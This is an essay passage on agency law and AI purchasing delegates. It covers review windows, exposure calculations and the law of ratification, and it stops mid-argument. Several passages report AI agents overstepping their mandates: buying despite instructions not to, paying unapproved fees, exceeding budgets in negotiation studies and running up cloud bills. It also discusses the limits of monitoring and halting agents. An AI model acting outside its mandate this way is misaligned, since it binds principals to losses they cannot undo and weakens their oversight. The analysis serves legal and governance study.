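# How machine-speed AI delegates remove the principal's time to review, object or ratify

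## Why a human agent's slowness protects the principal

An agent acts for another person, the principal, in dealings with outsiders, as lawyers, estate agents and employees who buy for their firms do. The principal saves time and gains expertise, but risks the agent making a deal the principal would have refused. With a human agent, the principal usually has time to notice such a deal and respond, because orders, deliveries and payments take time and one person can handle only so many of them. An AI system that buys and pays on someone's behalf can complete thousands of transactions before anyone looks.

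Most of the vocabulary comes from the common law of agency. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that no single US federal statute governs the subject. The usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative.

### The clerk and the order for card

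Suppose the owner of a small print shop employs a clerk to keep it stocked with paper and ink, and tells her to use the usual suppliers and spend no more than $500 per order. The shop is the principal (the owner decides for it), the clerk is the agent, and the paper merchant who takes her orders is the third party. The owner's instruction is the clerk's mandate, the principal's statement of what the agent may do and within what limits.

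Actual authority is the power to bind the principal that comes from what the principal told the agent. Under the Restatement, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the clerk has this authority when she reasonably believes, from what the owner has conveyed to her, that the owner wishes her to act as she does. That leaves some room for judgement. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an agent told to send a document overnight for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. Choosing a $95 courier over a $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable is probably within the agent's authority. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded it and may have to pay the extra $50.

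Suppose the clerk orders $3,000 of coated card. She has no actual authority to do so, but the order may still bind the shop through apparent authority. Both kinds of authority require a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that this belief is the agent's for actual authority and the third party's for apparent authority. If the merchant has filled the clerk's orders for six years, the owner has paid every invoice and nobody has mentioned a $500 limit, the merchant has a decent case that the order stands.

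The owner might also decide that the card was a good buy and ratify the purchase. Ratification is the principal's later acceptance of an unauthorised act. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, describes it in *Ratification* as a one-sided expression of assent, after which the act binds the principal as if the agent had held actual authority all along. Repudiation is a declaration that the act does not bind the principal. If the clerk had neither actual nor apparent authority, repudiation should free the shop. If she had apparent authority, the shop is still bound, and the owner has to ask the merchant to undo the sale as a favour. Separate legal rules govern how long the owner may take to choose.

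All this depends on finality, the point after which one side alone can no longer undo a payment or a contract. In practice, a merchant may still agree to cancel shortly after that point. A merchant who has not yet loaded the van loses almost nothing by cancelling, and will often do it for a regular customer whatever the legal position. Once a shop has started cutting the card for an order, it will not cancel.

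### Four steps before the van leaves

The review window is the time in which a principal can learn of a transaction and still stop, reverse or disown it at tolerable cost. To make use of it, the owner has to learn of the order, understand it, decide what to do, and get the objection to take effect. Call the four durations L, U, D and E, and let F be the time from the order to the moment when undoing it becomes too costly. The owner can rescue the transaction only if

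L + U + D + E < F.

Suppose the clerk sends the order at 4 p.m. on Monday and the merchant's van leaves at 7 a.m. on Wednesday, so F is 39 hours. The owner finds the copy at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, talks to the clerk, decides by noon and reaches the merchant by telephone at 12:15. The four steps have taken 20¼ hours, which leaves nearly 19 to spare. The times are invented but realistic for a small office.

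The principal had those hours because the purchase left traces that revealed it: the copy of the order in a tray, a delivery note, boxes by the back door, an invoice, a line on the monthly statement. The law does require some of this disclosure. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a *Notre Dame Law Review* article that applies agency law and economics to AI, sets out the relevant duties. An agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want, keep accounts, and disclose its own breaches. But other traces came from routine work. The clerk kept a copy of the order to check the delivery against, and drivers usually left boxes by the back door.

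Understanding took ten minutes because there was one odd line on a short list, and the person who wrote it sat across the room. It can be harder with other human agents. People often hire an agent because they lack the agent's skill, and Kolt gives the example of a company that cannot tell whether an outside engineer met the safety standards. More time would not help that company much, but the print shop owner can check his clerk's work because the clerk produces perhaps fifteen orders a day, few enough to read over coffee.

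The owner could have waited overnight to decide and lost very little of the chance to object, because the merchant's office closes at five too. The last step worked because the telephone call reached someone who could pull a sheet of paper out of a pile before Wednesday's delivery round. The call also had to reach the merchant, because telling only the clerk would revoke her actual authority but not her apparent authority, which rests on what the merchant reasonably believes.

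Hardly any of these delays were meant to protect the owner. Vans run on certain days because half-empty vans are expensive, and banks sent statements monthly because printing and posting them cost money. Firms wrote down their deliberate controls, such as second signatures on cheques, spending limits and audits, but they did not record delivery delays as controls. It is unclear how much money such delays saved, since few firms had a reason to count. When a firm buys a faster ordering system, the day of delay it removes is not on any list of controls.

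Slowness does not always protect the principal, because slow paperwork delays the discovery of a deal as well as the deal itself. If the owner relies on the monthly statement alone, L is several weeks, and the card is printed on and sold long before he finds out. He was safe on Tuesday because the deal happened to take longer to complete than he took to respond.

The clerk's pace also protects the principal in another way, even when he misses the first bad order. She writes orders one at a time and stops in the evening, so if she has misunderstood the mandate, she can repeat the mistake only as fast as she can write. This limits what later calculations will call exposure, the loss that can build up before someone stops the agent. She may also check with the principal before placing an order, because she knows she could have to answer for an overspend. Kolt points out that agency law sometimes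 requires an agent to seek clarification of an unclear instruction. If she asks first, the principal can review the order while he can still refuse it without loss.

### What an AI delegate can now do by itself

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates, buys, sells or pays on a principal's behalf. Older software needed the user to specify each action. According to Cheong and colleagues, the user of an AI agent states a goal and the system chooses the means. It breaks the goal into tasks, uses outside tools, retries what fails, and places holds and issues confirmations that other people come to rely on. Such a job can run for days or weeks.

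None of this makes the software an agent in law. The Restatement reserves that role for persons, which include companies and governments but not a program without legal capacity. Kolt uses the legal framework as a comparison, as do Cheong and colleagues, and the terms "principal" and "mandate" are also comparisons when the delegate is a machine. Cheong and colleagues observe that an AI agent has no assets or reputation to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. It therefore lacks one reason a clerk has to stop and ask. A developer can still build in that hesitation, but somebody has to choose to include it and leave it switched on. Kolt mentions AutoGPT, an early AI agent that asked for the user's consent before acting, and research on agents designed to be uncertain about their principal's goals.

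An AI delegate doing the clerk's job can handle most of a purchase. Kolt recounts that OpenAI's first AI agent, Operator, came out in January 2025 and could order groceries and book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. The payments company Stripe had already published a way for developers to add payments to AI agents in November 2024. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that completed a purchase its user didn't want, buying a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees.

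*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a longer trial, in which Anthropic put its AI model Claude in charge of an office vending machine in 2025. Claude worked out what employees wanted, found suppliers, set prices and managed the stock, but by the end of the month it had lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to staff who asked. A later version with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO" did well in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Bad judgement, rather than speed, explains those losses. For the print shop, the trial shows how many steps of running a small trading business a delegate could already attempt without a person in between.

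How reliably it can do so is less settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, still listed planning and booking travel among the tasks too complex for AI agents. But its evidence dates from before December 2025, and agents have improved too quickly since then to assume that limit still holds. Although someone still has to carry the boxes in, everything from noticing the shortage to paying the bill can in principle happen without the owner. His own four steps take as long as they ever did, unless he has tools to help him.

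### Speed as a problem for oversight, and the narrower problem of objecting in time

Kolt argues that the pace of AI agents weakens their principals' control over them. Monitoring is one of the main ways principals control agents, but it has always been incomplete because perfect information costs too much or requires skills the principal lacks. In Kolt's view, AI agents will cost even more to monitor, especially if they work at "superhuman speed and scale". They can reach that scale because a developer can copy one trained system any number of times, and a single platform can deal with billions of people. Human oversight alone is therefore inadequate, and relying on it too heavily would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Kolt considers using other AI systems as monitors, but warns that they are open to the same faults and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them.

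The same article also gives the best reason to doubt that AI delegates must be worse than clerks in this respect. Developers can design them to record everything they do, automatically and in detail, which no clerk ever did. Such a log could cut the learning step from a day to seconds. It would help less with understanding, because someone still has to make sense of the entries, and there would be several thousand to read if the delegate placed several thousand orders.

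Gardhouse and colleagues apply the argument to the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override or reverse their outputs, and halt them "in a safe state". Most AI agents may not count as high-risk under the Act, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the requirement works even for those that do. It depends on people being able to follow the system's behaviour in real time and to halt or reverse what it does. An emergency off-switch that responds to certain events works only if somebody has specified those events in advance. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may not be one. Restoring the print shop's purchasing software to yesterday's version, for example, does not bring back the money it has paid out since. Kolt co-wrote this article,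 so it develops his argument more than it independently confirms it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a similar concern, but about autonomy. It argues that people have "fewer chances to intervene" when something goes wrong with an AI agent, because the agent acts directly on the world, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read first. This would also be true of an agent that worked at a human clerk's pace if nobody had to approve its orders, so it supports the argument about speed only indirectly.

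All three works are about whether people can supervise AI agents. Whether a principal has time to object to a particular transaction is a narrower question, and the answer can be different. If a delegate places one order a day, writes a perfectly clear log and pays by a method that settles at once, its owner can monitor it easily and will know of a bad purchase within seconds. But knowing won't help him, because F is practically zero. If the delegate instead places 5,000 orders an hour, each of which the owner can cancel free of charge for a week, nobody could watch it as it works. Yet the owner could sort the list by price on Friday afternoon and cancel whatever looks absurd. He would probably catch the coated card, though perhaps not the subtler mistakes.

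The general claim seems right as far as it goes, but it does not establish the narrower one. Establishing that also requires knowing how soon the delegate's transactions become final and how many go through before a stop takes effect. *Regulating AI Agents* discusses irreversible actions, which bears on the first question, and Kolt's point about scale bears on the second, but neither gives a figure for the time an owner would have left.

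## How speed, volume and fast settlement close the window

An AI delegate can complete each purchase faster than a clerk, make more purchases, and pay by a method that becomes final sooner. These usually occur together, but any one alone can take away the owner's chance to object.

### Losing the time to one cause at a time

Speed alone mostly removes the time before the commitment. A clerk who wants coated card may spend a morning collecting quotes, and the owner can overhear a call or notice a catalogue open on her desk. A delegate can compare suppliers and place the order within a minute. If the van still leaves on Wednesday morning, F is as long as before, but the owner has lost the morning when they could have said no at no cost to anyone. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder who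 told an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. A human assistant would probably have mentioned the fee while arranging the slot.

Volume can do harm even when each purchase is slow. If a firm runs 1,000 copies of a delegate and each takes a day to make one purchase, the owner still has 1,000 purchases to review every day. Free cancellation helps only if the owner knows which purchases to check.

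Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes a case in which an agent's mistake did harm because the sale was final. Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, asked her agent to suggest replacements for a swimsuit she had returned. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but an email confirmed the purchase anyway, because the approval step covered credit cards but not the store credit she had. She couldn't cancel the order. The same agent also booked a restaurant for an evening when she had other plans, but she could undo that mistake because the restaurant agreed to cancel and waive its no-show fee of $50 a head.

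Some agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, says stablecoins suit payments between machines partly because the payments become final almost instantly. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, notes that Regulation E, the US rule that protects consumers in electronic transfers from their bank accounts, does not so far cover crypto payment systems. Consumers who pay this way therefore depend on the seller's goodwill to get their money back.

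### The exposure formula

A simple formula gives the possible loss:

exposure = transactions per hour × average loss per transaction × hours until the delegate stops.

The last term is the sum of the four steps, L + U + D + E, except that the owner's decision now has to take effect on the delegate as well as on the merchant. The average loss is taken over all transactions, good and bad, so if 5% of £50 orders are worthless and the rest are fine, it is £2.50 per order.

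A clerk might place 12 such orders a day, while a delegate might place 10 a minute around the clock. In both cases, the owner checks once a day and can stop the agent then.

| | Clerk | AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Orders between checks | 12 | 14,400 |
| Money committed | £600 | £720,000 |
| Loss if 5% of orders are worthless | £30 | £36,000 |

In this example, the delegate is as careful as the clerk, and the owner is equally diligent with both. The delegate's exposure is higher only because it places 1,200 times as many orders. To limit that exposure to the clerk's £30, the owner would have to stop the delegate within 72 seconds.

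The daily figures are for a fault that begins just after a check. If it begins at a random moment, the wait until the next check averages 12 hours, and both losses halve on average. But the £36,000 figure depends on errors being scattered among good orders. A delegate that has misread its mandate may get every order wrong, and then £720,000 is a better guide to the owner's possible loss.

How much of this he can recover depends on how soon the orders become final. If he can cancel any order less than F hours old at no cost, he loses money only on the older ones, so only the hours until the stop, minus F, count towards his loss. A 20-hour cancellation period cuts the loss from £36,000 to £6,000. A 24-hour period cuts it to nothing, provided that he can identify the bad orders and cancel hundreds of them before the period runs out. If payment settles at once, he loses the full amount.

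### Errors that build on errors

The formula assumes that bad orders are independent, but a delegate can also act on the results of its own mistakes. Suppose it misreads the stock count and buys forty boxes of card. It might then rent storage for the boxes and advertise cheap business cards to use them up. Each step makes sense given the one before, but an owner who finds the mistake late has to deal with a lease and a list of customers as well as the card.

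InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes the clearest real example. An operator gave an AI agent full access to an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent decided it needed five large servers with supporting equipment, then repeatedly reapplied its set-up template, which duplicated the equipment. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged his card $6,531.30. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

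Kelly, who writes for a software vendor, cautions that the story rests on an account by Lan Tian, a network engineer, and on the operator's statements, because the underlying records cannot be independently checked. The same pattern would arise if a delegate rented a set of servers for £10 an hour, added an identical set every hour and never switched one off. It would spend £10 in the first hour, £20 in the second and £240 in the twenty-fourth, for a total of £3,000 over the day, compared with £240 for a single set. If the owner stopped it after 12 hours, the bill would be £780, so halving the delay would save about three quarters of the money. With separate errors, it would save only half. Compounding therefore makes late discovery more expensive than the simple formula suggests.

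Visa, which commissioned a study of agent payments using data from the analytics firm Artemis, warns that there is "no settled way to unwind" a mistaken payment once money passes through chains of agents paying other agents.

### The reviewer who falls behind

Suppose an owner hires a reviewer to read the delegate's orders as they come in. The reviewer checks one every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour, without tiring. The delegate places 600 an hour, so the number of unread orders grows by 480 each hour. After eight hours, 3,840 orders are unread, and reading them would take another 32 hours even if the delegate placed no more.

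If she reviews the orders in the sequence they were placed, one from the end of the first hour waits four hours for review, and one from the end of the eighth waits 32. The learning step L was about the same every day for the clerk's orders, but here it grows for as long as the delegate runs. With a 24-hour cancellation period, every order placed after the sixth hour would be final before she reached it, even if she never slept.

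She can find out that something is wrong by reading a sample of the orders. If 5% of them are worthless and she picks 120 at random, the chance of seeing no bad order is 0.95 to the power of 120, or about 0.2%. She would almost certainly know within an hour that she should stop the delegate, but she still wouldn't know which of the other 480 orders to cancel. If the fault affected only one order in 10,000, she would find it in about one of every 80 samples of that size.

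### How often buying agents exceed their budget

The 5% in these examples is an assumption. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that AI agents shopping for a mobile phone went substantially over the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time with a mid-range budget. It doesn't name the study, but the source is probably *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). That paper covers far more than phones, but its results match the other findings the firm lists, such as agents revealing their budgets and paying above the retail price.

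Zhu and colleagues had AI models haggle with each other in simulated sales of electronic devices, vehicles and real estate. They collected real retail prices for 100 products, had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale prices, and used a random sample of 50 products. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the wholesale price, and was told never to exceed it. GPT-4o tracked the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted. A negotiation with no result after 30 rounds counted as a rejection.

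The 10% figure fits only the weakest buyer, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that went over budget in 11.76% of negotiations. The paper's text also puts GPT-3.5 above 10%, but its table of results gives 6.25%. The other seven models ranged from 0.36% to 4.78%. All the breaches came from the three settings where the budget was below the retail price. If each setting had the same number of negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B failed nearly 20% of the time in those three. In the tightest setting, the buyer should have walked away, because no seller could meet the budget without a loss. The study is therefore better evidence about tight budgets than about everyday shopping.

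All nine models are also old. Across six of them, Zhu and colleagues found that better negotiators tended to misbehave less (a correlation of −0.67), so current models may well misbehave less too. Researchers still measure the problem. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a newer negotiation test, counts offering or accepting a price worse than the agent's limit as a critical violation.

Even at 0.36%, the best rate in the study, a clerk with 12 orders a day would break her budget about once every three weeks, while the delegate would do so 52 times a day. Unlike the worthless orders in the table, these would not all be total losses. A buyer who pays £55 against a £50 limit has lost £5 and still has the goods.

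Some of the losses in the study came from purchases within the authority the owner gave the delegate, so he can hardly disown them. Buyers with generous budgets bargained less hard, and several models sometimes paid more than the retail price after revealing what they could spend. When the seller used a strong model, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer. On £720,000 of orders a day, 2% is about £14,000.

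An experiment with real goods suggests that agents can also make deals that are merely pointless. In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees with $100 each and closed 186 deals, according to *AI börjar shoppa loss* from the Swedish site Realtid. One participant ended up with exactly the same snowboard they already owned, and participants rated their deals four out of seven on average.

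### How much agents actually pay

The best figures on payment volume concern x402, a protocol developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare that went live in May 2025. An agent requests a paid service, such as a data query, from a website, and the site returns a price. The agent signs a stablecoin transfer. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays the network fee.

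Three counts of these payments differ widely. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the crypto firm Keyrock, uses a total that includes everything. Visa's study leaves out payments that looked like tests or self-trading. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted every x402 payment they could identify on one blockchain, Base, over the 280 days to June 2026.

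| Count | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |

The averages here are simple division. Visa describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", which its own totals contradict.

Most of this activity may not be commerce. Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where it ended up. In 21% of the payments, the money provably went round in a closed loop or a wallet paid itself. Another 64% passed between wallets with linked funding, which could be someone inflating the total or a company moving money between its own accounts. Only 15% reached anyone outside such a group. The independent trade was worth between $188,000, the amount that demonstrably reached a listed service,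 and $20.3 million. Even the higher figure is less than half of the headline total.

The relevant figure for the exposure formula is how fast one payer can make payments. The 491,587 paying wallets on Base averaged about one payment a day. The busiest wallet made 8.44% of all the payments, or 29 a minute over the 280 days, nearly three times the pace of the delegate in the example. It may well be one of three wallets that spent November 2025 paying themselves. So the payment system can handle that pace, but there is little sign of genuine buyers paying that fast.

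The small size of the payments limits the damage. At Visa's average of 14 cents, a delegate making 600 payments an hour would commit about $2,000 a day, far less than £720,000. Card payments are closer to £50, but they were much rarer when the card networks last gave a count. By December 2025, Visa and its partners had completed only "hundreds" of agent-initiated transactions. That may have changed, since Mint reports that the use of personal agents has grown rapidly in recent weeks. A delegate that places £50 orders ten times a minute is still hypothetical.

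### Runaway bills

There are few well-documented cases of AI agents overspending in 2025 and 2026, and most involve computing bills rather than purchases from outside traders. The DN42 case is the most detailed. InfoQ pairs it with a three-person agency's $14,000 bill for a single day, but attackers had stolen that agency's access keys, so the bill is better evidence of how fast charges can build up on a cloud account than of AI agents' judgement.

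The other accounts involve smaller sums or weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) interviewed the chief executive of Maxio, a software company, whose agent ran up about $1,000 in one weekend. He reacted, "Wow, I just got here quickly." Improvado, which sells marketing software, describes an incident of its own in which an agent cost roughly $278 a day and ran for days because no alert was in place and nobody had looked at the bill. Innovative Systems Global's *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (2026) describes four agents stuck in a retry loop. It reports the largest sum of the group, but its evidence is the weakest because the account is secondhand and came five months after the event.

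These cases support the part of the formula about time. In the DN42 and Improvado incidents, people learned of the spending from a bill, a day or more after it began. None of the cases shows a delegate binding its principal to thousands of contracts. The best-known automated disaster of that kind, at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, did not involve an AI delegate. The small number of cases is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because companies have little reason to publish them.

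AWS reduced the DN42 operator's bill by 71%, to $1,894, a concession similar to the paper merchant's favour to a regular customer. A supplier that has rented out its own machines can afford a larger concession than a seller who has shipped £36,000 of goods to a stranger.

### Was the old window any use?

One could object that losing a day or two of review time may matter little, because principals often failed to use the time they had. Nick Leeson hid trading losses at Barings Bank for more than two years before they brought the bank down in 1995, and smaller frauds by trusted bookkeepers are well known.

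As the objection says, a window protects nobody who leaves it unused. But the clerk in the worked example loses £30 a day, so she would take 1,200 days, more than three years, to lose what the delegate loses in one day. A slow pace would not have helped Barings, because a trader can lose a fortune in very few transactions. The difference between an AI delegate and an agent who handles large sums is therefore much smaller than the print shop example suggests. Leeson also worked to lengthen L through concealment, whereas a delegate that has made an honest mistake will usually have left a record of it.

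That record supports a better objection, that people can log, monitor and stop software faster than they can a person. If an automatic check recognises the fault and halts the delegate within a minute, the exposure in the example is £25, slightly less than the clerk's. U and D fall almost to zero because nobody has to read or decide anything at that moment.

The cloud cases show that an alert can reach the principal in time to limit the loss. According to InfoQ, AWS records the start of a new server within minutes, while the cost can take up to a day to appear in the billing data. The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average, so an alert on new servers and a prompt response could have stopped it after perhaps $25 to $50. A spending alert could have come up to a day late. Both kinds of alert were available before the incident, so how soon the principal could step in depended on which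 one somebody had set up.

An automatic check works best when the fault is easy to describe in advance, such as a very large server on a hobby project. Checking is harder when the purchase looks ordinary and only the principal knows he didn't want it. A separate Fortune article (2026) describes an agent told to find a shirt but not to buy it. The agent buys the shirt and the user disputes the charge. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider has his instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Somebody has to put them together, which can take days, and the delegate can keep buying in the meantime unless it is put on hold.

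## What the law of ratification assumes about time

When an agent buys something the principal never wanted, the law sometimes lets the principal refuse it. But an act within the agent's actual or apparent authority binds the principal at once, however foolish it was. Ratification and repudiation matter only for acts outside both kinds of authority.

### The purchases that an owner can still refuse

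Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a US teaching text, lists actual authority, apparent authority, ratification and estoppel as ways an agent's contract can bind a principal. Estoppel stops people from denying an impression they gave when someone else has relied on it.

The print shop's owner always had more time to cancel an order in practice than the law gave him, because merchants would often cancel even a valid order as a favour. Once purchases become final within seconds, he loses those informal cancellations, and he can undo only some of the same purchases under the law of unauthorised acts.

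Suppose the shop's owner now uses an AI delegate, with a mandate to restock paper and ink from the usual suppliers. Between ten at night and six in the morning, it misreads a stock file and places 5,000 orders for card, at £50 each, with 250 online sellers the shop has never used. Each seller has received 20 orders, and the total is £250,000, by the time the owner arrives at nine.

The orders break the mandate, so they lack actual authority, but apparent authority is harder to rule out. Each seller saw an ordinary order from a business with a working card and a delivery address, both of which the owner had given the delegate. A court might well decide that this was enough to create apparent authority. *Authority of Agents* sets out model rules for international contracts from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works to harmonise private law. Its official commentary gives the example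 of a finance chief who repeatedly made unauthorised deals with a bank while the board let them pass. When one turned out badly, the board could not object to it. An owner who let last month's odd purchases pass may likewise lose the right to disown this month's.

The 250 sellers may all be unable to show apparent authority. US courts have used several labels for the kind of agreement they would then have at nine o'clock. Lindley argues in *Delegated Contract Formation* that no contract exists, because the principal has never assented to one. On that view, the owner owes nothing yet and repudiation only confirms this, but he risks turning the orders into contracts by something he does or fails to do next.

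No court seems to have decided whether a principal ratified an AI delegate's purchases, and scholars who debate agency law and AI have mostly written about other parts of agency law. Even where the rules for human agents are settled, applying them to the overnight orders requires inference.

### What an unread log tells the owner

A principal's consent to an unauthorised act counts only if he knows all the material facts, according to the notes to California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*. But under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a principal who knows that he lacks the facts and ratifies anyway takes the risk of what he doesn't know.

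DeMott adds that the consent must be to something specific, and illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled his client's car accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money. The court held that this was not clear without more facts, since nothing the client had signed stated that accepting the money would ratify the settlement.

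A log nobody has opened fairly clearly gives the owner no knowledge, because the test is what he knew, not what he could have looked up. If a notification on his phone shows 5,000 orders and £250,000 spent, he still doesn't know the sellers or the terms, but any sensible person would go and look. If he then ratifies without looking, the Restatement's commentary lets a court find that he chose to ratify without knowing the details.

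In *King v. Rea* (1889), a man's brother had bought a ranch in his name and signed promissory notes for the price. The man heard about it from someone named Goff soon after returning to the area. Reed, writing for the Colorado Supreme Court, held that this was enough to require him to find out the rest. An owner who sees only the night's total on a dashboard learns about as much as the man learned from Goff.

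It is less clear how much a principal must know to ratify. In 2019 a split panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a jury could find a student loan company liable for unlawful calls by debt collectors it had never hired directly. The company's audits had noted improper collection practices, but it kept accepting the payments. The law firm Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification* (2019) warned of wide effects on agency law. Yet the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction revised in March 2025, still requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. An owner who saw only a total and then used the card might have ratified under the 2019 reasoning, but is unlikely to have done so under the instruction's wording.

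An "accept all" button is an easier case. The owner who presses it at five past nine knows that he has not read the 5,000 orders, so he could not later plead ignorance of their contents. Reading them first, at 30 seconds each, would take him nearly 42 hours. Courts developed the knowledge rule for principals who could learn a deal's material facts from one letter and could therefore reasonably be asked to read it.

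### When silence becomes assent

A principal who does nothing may still be bound. Colt explained why for the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Foster v. Rockwell* (1870). For years, Theron Rockwell had used a firm of Boston brokers to buy materials for making gunpowder, always for delivery in Boston. On 19 October he ordered nitrate of soda. The brokers could find none that could be sent from Boston, so they bought some for delivery to a carrier in New York, and on 21 October they posted him a letter with all the details. He did not reply. On 26 October they wrote again, suggesting that the cargo had sunk in Long Island Sound, and on 29 October he objected for the first time.

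The court made him pay. Its first ground was apparent authority, since the sellers knew nothing of the Boston habit. But a majority thought his silence "equally decisive". A principal who learns that his agent has exceeded instructions must object at once, and cannot wait to see whether the purchase turns out well. Colt added that courts infer approval from silence more readily when an agent misuses a real power than when a stranger acts without any. They would therefore infer it more readily from the silence of a delegate's owner, who switched it on and gave it a mandate.

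The cargo had probably sunk before Rockwell received the first letter, so a prompt objection could not have saved it. Colt held that this made no difference. Ratification reaches back to the date of the purchase, so the goods were already Rockwell's when they sank. In the four steps, the legal clock starts when L ends, at the moment the principal learns of the deal, and F does not affect it. This rule gives the delegate's owner some protection, because his silence while he is asleep does not count against him. But he can also have a duty to object when objecting can no longer prevent any loss.

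Contracts normally require a person's own assent, so it is odd that a principal's silence can create one. Harris (2024), in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, studied the history of ratification, particularly 15 Supreme Court cases, to explain this. He concludes that the only issue is whether to treat the agent's assent to the deal as the principal's, and that it is a mistake to look for the principal's own. Harris thinks this treatment is justified if the principal knew the material facts and either approved the deal, tried to profit from it or "waited too long to express disapproval".

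How long the owner can stay silent before he ratifies an order depends on how other people will interpret his silence. The Texas case *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate* quotes the Restatement's test, under which silence can count as assent when a reasonable person would have spoken up to correct the impression it gives. In Rockwell's time, people expected an answer to a business letter, but online sellers hear nothing from most satisfied customers, so they will take the owner's silence to mean that the orders stand. That probably gives him a reason to speak up quickly. However, DeMott reports that South African law treats conduct as ratification only if it has no other reasonable explanation. If an owner has 5,000 orders to review, an obvious explanation for his silence about one is that he had not reached it yet.

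The volume makes it hard for the owner to reply promptly if he insists on reading everything first. At eight hours a day, 42 hours of reading takes just over five working days, or about a week including a weekend. Rockwell objected eight days after his brokers posted their letter. The court did not fix a number of days, and a judge might well allow more time for 5,000 orders than for one. The safer course is to refuse everything on the first morning, with a single message to each of the 250 sellers, and reorder later whatever the shop can use. Software can send those messages in a minute or two. The number of orders would then hardly matter to the owner's legal position, although he may still have trouble getting his money back.

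A principal who disavows a purchase has to tell the right people. The rancher in *King v. Rea* told Goff on 2 June that he had not authorised the purchase and did not want the place. Reed held that this was no disavowal, because the rancher should have told his brother, the sellers or both. If software is not a person who can receive notice, an owner who types a complaint into the delegate's chat window may have told nobody, even though this resembles telling the agent. Switching the delegate off stops further orders but doesn't inform the sellers either.

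Conduct can also outweigh words. The rancher moved in that June but did not disown the notes until 10 September, after nearly three months on the property. DeMott treats keeping the benefit of a deal as consistent with consent to it, although a principal may be able to show that he didn't know the details or had a separate right to the benefit. UNIDROIT's commentary describes a buyer whose agent agreed to too high a price. The buyer ratifies the purchase by paying the bill by bank transfer, even if he never mentions it to anyone. By the same reasoning, the print shop ratifies an order when its owner knowingly starts cutting the card.

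When payment is automatic, paying for a purchase no longer shows that the owner decided to accept it. If the delegate that placed the orders also paid for them, the payments are not evidence of what the owner wanted, and it would be circular to treat them as his approval. A standing instruction from the owner to settle every invoice on arrival is a closer case, because he chose it himself. But he gave it before any of these purchases existed, and later consent requires knowledge of the act, so the instruction probably does not ratify them either, at least until he sees the payments and leaves them alone.

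### An option on every contract

DeMott's analysis shows that ratification can give the principal an unfair advantage over the third party. The right to ratify works like a financial option, which is a right to buy at a fixed price without any duty to do so. The principal decides after the agent has made the deal, knowing how the market has moved since. In the meantime, the third party believes it has a contract and may turn other buyers away, while the principal can look for better terms elsewhere before deciding.

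Let K be the price in the contract and S the price of the same goods when the owner decides. If the contract binds him from the start, his gain or loss is S − K. If he may choose, he ratifies only when S is above K, so he gets

the larger of S − K and 0.

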